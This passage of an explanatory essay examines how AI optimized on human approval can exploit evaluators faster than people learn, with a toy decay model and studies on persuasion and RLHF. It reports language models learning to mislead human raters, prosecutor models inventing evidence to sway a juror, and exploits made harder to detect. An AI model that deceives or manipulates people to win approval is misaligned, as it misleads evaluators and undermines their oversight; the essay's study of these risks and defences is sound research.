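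Practice can also improve people's judgement of their own ability. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), volunteers estimated the probability that each of 100 pictures showed a particular kind of cell, with feedback after every picture. They then practised with predictions from an AI. The paper reports that an AI whose stated probabilities didn't match its accuracy helped people bring their own probabilities closer to their own accuracy. So the best AI for training evaluators may not be the one that gives the best advice.

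Some evidence comes from *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), which describes reviewers who assessed conversations with a company's AI agent. Auditors checked a sample of the reviewers' work and gave them feedback. Over the months, the reviewers' agreement scores with the auditors rose by 0.11 to 0.16, depending on the aspect of the conversation being judged. This was one deployment without a comparison group, and the company also changed other parts of the process, so feedback may not account for the whole improvement.

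AI assistance is a less reliable substitute for feedback. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" and asked them to assess its answers to difficult questions. In the first study, some of the 192 participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They did better than the other participants on questions the AI had got wrong, but not overall.

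In the second study, people checked the AI's answers by searching the web, and half of them got guidance from the AI on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Research that feels thorough can therefore increase trust in an AI, as a good track record does, even when its answers don't justify that trust.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either people or the AI alone. They found that much of the benefit could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the AI's answer when they didn't. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. This strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and it gives them no way to catch the AI's mistakes on questions they can't answer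 themselves.

Evaluators who judge work they can't check are much like the students who got no feedback. A programmer who approves code may have moved on to other work by the time it fails, and a person who rates a medical answer may never hear what happened to the patient. Training an AI on human approval can also raise evaluators' error rates, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

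Evaluators may also have to rate unlabelled answers from several models. Quiz takers could learn to distrust their one persuader after earlier mistakes, but these evaluators wouldn't know which model wrote each answer. They would have to learn which features of an answer tend to accompany mistakes, and that would also require feedback.

Replacing evaluators often would make the AI even harder to resist. Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest at the first question, and a company that used each evaluator only once would have all of them face the AI at that point. If the lead shrank as fast as it did in the quiz, it would average 13 points for people who judged one answer and 8.5 for people who judged ten. But new evaluators wouldn't have had time to develop the kind of trust that grew over five days in the Google DeepMind study. Rotation does the least harm if experienced evaluators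 pass on what they have learned, for example by writing down mistakes to look for.

An employer can supply some of the missing feedback by mixing in answers that experts have already checked and telling evaluators afterwards whether they judged those answers correctly. If one answer in 20 has been checked, someone who judges 100 a day gets five corrections a day, while someone who leaves after 20 gets one. Jones and colleagues' first experiment suggests that a few corrections can reduce trust in an unreliable AI even on questions people can't judge. But the checked answers have to contain the sort of mistakes the AI makes elsewhere. If experts can check only the easy questions and the AI gets those right, evaluators will learn to approve its mistakes on the hard ones.

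## Whether people can adapt as fast as machines search

Evaluators who get a few corrections a day can learn which mistakes an AI tends to make. That protects them only while the AI keeps making the same mistakes. If developers retrain it every week on the evaluators' own ratings, it may find another exploit before most evaluators can recognise the last one.

### A model of decay and replacement

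The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real exploit. An exploit starts with a yield y₀, such as the share of evaluators who approve a wrong answer because of it. As people learn, the yield falls to y₀e^(−rt) after t days. After T days the optimizer switches to a new exploit, which starts at y₀ again. By the same calculation as for booster lessons, the average yield is then

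y₀ × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With a half-life of 30 days, r is about 0.023 a day.

| The optimizer replaces the exploit every | Average yield, as a share of y₀ |
|---|---|
| Year | 12% |
| 90 days | 42% |
| 30 days | 72% |
| Week | 92% |
| Day | 99% |

People learn at the same rate in every row. If exploits are replaced daily, people would have to learn fast enough to halve each exploit's effectiveness in about ten hours to cut the average yield to half of y₀.

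This changes if learning transfers between exploits, so that each one reduces the next one's starting yield by a share g. After n exploits, the next one starts at y₀(1 − g)ⁿ, where y₀ is the original yield. If g is 2%, about 13% of the original yield remains after 100 exploits, compared with all of it if g is zero. An optimizer that switches exploits daily gets through 100 in about three months, while one that switches yearly needs a century. Faster search defeats people who learn one trick at a time, but when learning transfers, it can also exhaust a family of related tricks sooner.

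That version overstates how fast people adapt, because they learn less from one day of an exploit than from a year of it. Suppose instead that each exploit weakens the next by g times the share of its own force that has decayed by the time it is replaced, or g(1 − e^(−rT)). With daily replacement, each exploit then weakens the next by less than 0.05%, and the family's starting yield takes just over four years to halve, compared with 34 days in the simpler version. However fast the optimizer switches, the family's half-life can't fall below h/g, where h is the half-life of a single exploit. Here that is 30/0.02, or 1,500 days.

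A higher g would greatly reduce the minimum. With the rough transfer ratio from *Bad News*, just under a third, the minimum would be about 100 days. But nobody wrote the headlines in that experiment to evade the lesson, whereas an optimizer keeps whatever works on people as they are now. It will therefore tend to find exploits that people's earlier lessons don't cover, even if nobody plans this.

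The model also favours the optimizer by assuming that a new exploit of equal strength is always available, whereas real searches usually find the easy gains first.

### Where the model breaks

If each person meets an exploit only once, they can't learn to resist it from their own experience. They might still hear about it from others, but if the optimizer writes a different message for everyone, other people's stories may not help them recognise the one they receive. So far, tailoring messages to individuals has made them only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to raised its effect on their opinions by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

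If victims never find out, r is close to zero and the optimizer doesn't have to replace any exploits. Over a long search, the exploits that stay in use are the ones nobody notices, because the others lose their effect and drop out. The most harmful exploits could therefore be old ones.

New people also keep old exploits alive. If a fraction m of the audience leaves each day and newcomers who have learned nothing take their place, an exploit that the optimizer never replaces settles at

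y₀ × m / (r + m)

With the same 30-day half-life, it keeps 11% of its force when evaluators stay for a year on average, 32% when they stay for 90 days and 81% when they stay for ten days.

An optimizer can also take resistance into account. Google's ad auction did this by penalizing ads that taught people to ignore ads, which worked because people noticed which ads wasted their time. If people can't tell when they are being exploited, an optimizer scored on their lasting trust could do as well by making its exploits harder to detect as by removing them.

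In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to persuade a harder audience. The models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, and another language model played the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor made up. The prosecutors earned a substantial reward only for raising the juror's stated probability of guilt. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

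After 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the two main models raised that probability by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 and 37 points before training. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. About 73% of the smaller model's arguments included false information when it trained against the neutral juror, and nearly all did when it trained against the stubborn one. In this experiment, a more sceptical audience led to more lying. But the juror was stubborn only in its starting belief. It learned nothing from one case to the next, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the audience adapts too.

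### Slow customs and vigilant people

The essayist and investor Graham (2010) argued in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* that customs form too slowly to protect people from accelerating technology. He was writing about things people like too much, such as cigarettes and the internet, rather than about deception. He argued that technology concentrates what people enjoy, as it turned opium into heroin, and that societies eventually develop protective customs, which he calls social antibodies. This took about 100 years for smoking, and he thought laws against it could pass only after customs had changed. He concluded that unless customs start to form faster, people will have to work out their own defences, and suspecting everything new will become more reasonable.

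Graham added that even being suspicious of new things isn't enough, because familiar things change. He wrote that he got hooked on the internet because it became addictive while he was already using it. Evaluators face the same difficulty when a developer updates a model without changing its name, since what they learned about the old version may no longer apply.

Smoking may be an unusually slow example, though, because the harm takes decades to appear. For a long time, smokers had little evidence to learn from. Someone who sees a countdown clock reset can learn within seconds that the deadline is fake. Suspecting everything new would also make people reject many good things, a loss that Graham's essay doesn't measure.

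Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue more hopefully in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people must be fairly good at deciding whom to believe. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, yet people rely on one another's words more than any other animal does, and this could hardly have lasted if listening did them more harm than good. They suggest that people check what they hear as they work out what it means, mostly without noticing. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people track those around them without thinking and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

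Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to contradict this. He showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them whether each was true or false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if belief came first and doubt later. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had a reason to care about a Monishna. In a later experiment, false statements such as "Patrick is a good father" had consequences, and the effect disappeared.

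Their reply is convincing about ordinary life but less reassuring about evaluators. If people are vigilant mainly about what matters to them, someone paid to rate a medical answer for a stranger may check it less carefully than the patient would.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, told 80,000 Hours that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as an arms race between tricksters and initially gullible people. Chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans have become more open to information than that, and could do so safely because they also became better at checking it. Mercier thinks the bigger problem today is that people reject things that are true.

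He isn't worried about AI persuasion, though he said he knew little about language models. Anyone can already publish more articles than people will ever read, so the limit on persuasion is attention. A persuader whose messages go unread also gets no feedback to improve them. If a source keeps exaggerating or lying, people find out and stop listening.

The eight-week chatbot experiment supports the point about attention, but evaluators are paid to be attentive, and their ratings supply the feedback. The evolutionary argument also has a gap, because it requires only that listeners benefit on average. A source that is usually right can keep its audience while misleading it on particular subjects, and people may never correct a false belief that doesn't harm them.

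Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that AI may fail to trigger people's vigilance. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and one who is attentive to someone else's problem usually cares about them. A language model can produce both fluency and attentiveness easily, so neither is much evidence of knowledge or concern. It also has no visible motive, whereas a salesman's commission puts customers on guard.

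Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and notes that it could stop being true if people learn to judge AI, as they learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. That might happen if AI's mistakes come with cues people can detect. In terms of the model, he expects a high y₀ but leaves r open. In the quiz, people grew warier of Claude within ten questions, which shows that r can be well above zero, at least when people know the AI may mislead them.

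### What automated search might add

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes argues that machines might be especially good at finding what persuades people, because the task is short and feedback is cheap. A developer can show people different versions of a message, or pay them to talk to an AI and then ask what they believe. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. The developer can find out whether an explanation was convincing by asking the listener, but needs an expert to check whether it is correct. So it may be easier to train an AI to persuade than to explain things correctly, even if nobody wants a manipulative one.

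Barnes also set a demanding test in which a person talks to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie to them and can fake videos. The AI passes if, half the time, the person trusts it more than other sources for the next few days. She estimated a 15% chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, an AI could pass at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% each to an AI companion with as much influence as a charismatic partner and an assistant that people trust to filter their news.

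She called these "very made-up numbers", and they are not a forecast that automated search will win. She took the evolutionary argument seriously, and noted that political campaigns usually have small effects and that people's answers straight after a conversation are a poor measure of lasting belief. She argued against relying on vigilance because nobody has yet tested it against a persuader with unlimited time for each person.

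### How fast people, laws and machines have moved

The measured speeds of adaptation differ by several orders of magnitude. People adjusted to the travel website's rearranged menu in about 90 seconds and to the quality of Google's ads over weeks. They adjusted to banner ads over years, to the extent that learning explains the fall in clicks.

Laws usually take longer. Unwanted commercial email was a familiar nuisance by the mid-1990s, but the United States didn't pass a national law against it until 2003. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework still applied to no industry a year after parliament passed it. But in early 2024, less than three weeks after a fake message from President Biden reached voters in New Hampshire, American regulators declared that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. They could act quickly because the law already existed and everyone could see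 what the trick was. Regulators can't respond this way to an exploit that only the optimizer has found.

Published work on optimizing persuasion with real people has taken months, far slower than the daily replacement in the model. Meta released a tool that rewrites advertisers' text in November 2023 and began testing a version trained on people's clicks in February 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues collected conversations, trained models on them and tested the results between December 2024 and May 2025.

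They may not show how fast a determined company could test changes. If evaluators approve half of an AI's answers, detecting a change that raises this to 51% takes about 40,000 ratings of each version, by a common rule of thumb. A thousand evaluators who each rate 100 answers a day could supply enough ratings for one such comparison every day. A swindler who gets 100 replies a month would need decades to collect as many.

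Developers can get round this limit with a *reward model*, a program trained on past responses to predict how people will react to a new message. It can score thousands of drafts without showing them to anyone. But its predictions go out of date as people adapt, so the developer has to collect fresh responses, which slows the search even when it doesn't stop it.

### What optimization has achieved with real people

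Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. In it, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with political statements before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of the conversations. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, wages for those 56,283 conversations would have cost about $170,000.

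The method increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.32 points with open models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o. The average gain was only 0.63 points with commercial models that their developers had trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar to leave much choice. They expect a search across different persuasion strategies to do better than theirs, which chose only among replies that followed one strategy.

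Most of the gains seem to have come from giving people more information. Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and the most persuasive combinations of model and method made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. The reward model also reduced the accuracy of the open models' claims by 2.2 percentage points. The inaccuracy itself doesn't appear to have caused the gains, because telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

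This exploit is hard to learn to resist. More evidence is normally a good reason to change one's mind, and nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. Someone who learned to discount long lists of facts would also discount a good doctor or an honest reference book.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift from conversations with GPT-4o remained. If the shift fades exponentially towards zero, its half-life is about three weeks. Barnes had noted that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently, as long as the two talk again before the effect wears off. If a weekly conversation restored the full effect each time, the shift would average about 90% of its initial size. But the experiments didn't test repeated attempts on the same issue, and people might well grow warier after several.

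*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a different pattern, in which 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. The researchers began with a model that had stopped refusing requests to be more persuasive after it was trained on conspiracy websites. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, in which one had persuaded people more than the other, added only 0.03.

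Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation added almost nothing and that predicting people's responses helped. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Dalmiere and colleagues' participants read fixed texts instead of having a conversation, and the gain from imitation is relative to a model trained on conspiracy theories, which may have been a weak baseline. With about 167 people per group, the 0.03 also has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, so persuading people in writing was hard for every model.

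*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test by Meta. The company built a reward model from past ads that differed only in their text, then used it to train a language model called AdLlama. For ten weeks, 34,849 American advertisers got suggestions from either AdLlama or a model that imitated well-written ads. The AdLlama group's click-through rate was 6.7% higher, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, judging from the reported significance level.

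A clearer advertisement can also get more clicks, so the gain may not come from manipulation. The test also couldn't show whether the new text taught people to ignore ads, because Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned advertisers rather than users. The same Facebook user could see ads from both groups, so any distrust AdLlama caused would have lowered clicks for both groups. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further by using clicks on live ads as feedback, and aims to beat the text people wrote for the same product.

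Effects on simulated people have been much larger, such as the 86-point shifts in the Old Bailey cases. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained persuaders entirely on the reactions of other language models. The persuaders became better at convincing those models of false facts, such as that a writer had worked in Paris rather than Munich.

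Such gains may not carry over to people. Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, had five people debate with an AI and then had a language model imitate each of them in the same debates. The AI's scores with the real people correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50 with its scores with the imitations, and another language model gave those scores. Still, an imperfect stand-in can be good enough. In the two-squares experiment, the program that had practised on simulated players worked almost as well on people.

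### Whether AI can speed up the defence

If people learn too slowly to keep up with automated search, software might be fast enough to protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A similar tool could check claims during a conversation, which would help against the large amounts of information that proved so persuasive. It would help less against claims that are accurate but selective.

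AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian initiative against misinformation, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which talking to a language model reduced their confidence in conspiracy theories, whether or not they thought they were talking to a person. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford treats this general ability to persuade as good news. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that the same kind of conversation can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Mercier argues that if AI makes all writing more engaging, reliable news should benefit most, because people already see much more of it than of fake news. Evaluators don't get this benefit, because all the answers they judge come from the system under test.

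A filter also has to keep up with new exploits. If it learns to block each exploit D days after the exploit first appears, and the optimizer switches exploits every T days, each one works for D/T of its time in use, or for all of it if D is greater than T. With a three-day delay, an exploit replaced monthly works 10% of the time, while one replaced daily works the whole time. Defenders can do better by running the same search themselves and training the filter on exploits before anyone uses them. But as with detectors of fake images, an attacker with access to the filter can search for exploits that pass it.

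Barnes proposed filters to separate manipulative from informative content, but thought this would very likely require progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A filter learns from examples that people have labeled as manipulative or not, so if a manipulative technique fools the labelers, the filter will learn to let it through.

Developers who train their own AI can also change what the optimizer rewards. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, examples of honest arguments and a penalty for dishonest ones. Improving a model's ability to spot invented claims didn't reliably make it more honest. The penalty relies on someone recognising dishonesty, which was easier in this study than it would be in most conversations because the list of evidence was fixed.

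Developers can also slow the search, which the public can't do to an advertiser or a swindler. In the model, retraining every 90 days instead of every week reduces an exploit's average yield from 92% to 42% of its starting level. By day 90, the yield is down to about 12%, so ratings from the end of the cycle would be the safest to train on. Waiting helps only if evaluators find out about their mistakes in the meantime. It also delays every real improvement to the AI, which gives a company with fast competitors a reason not to wait.
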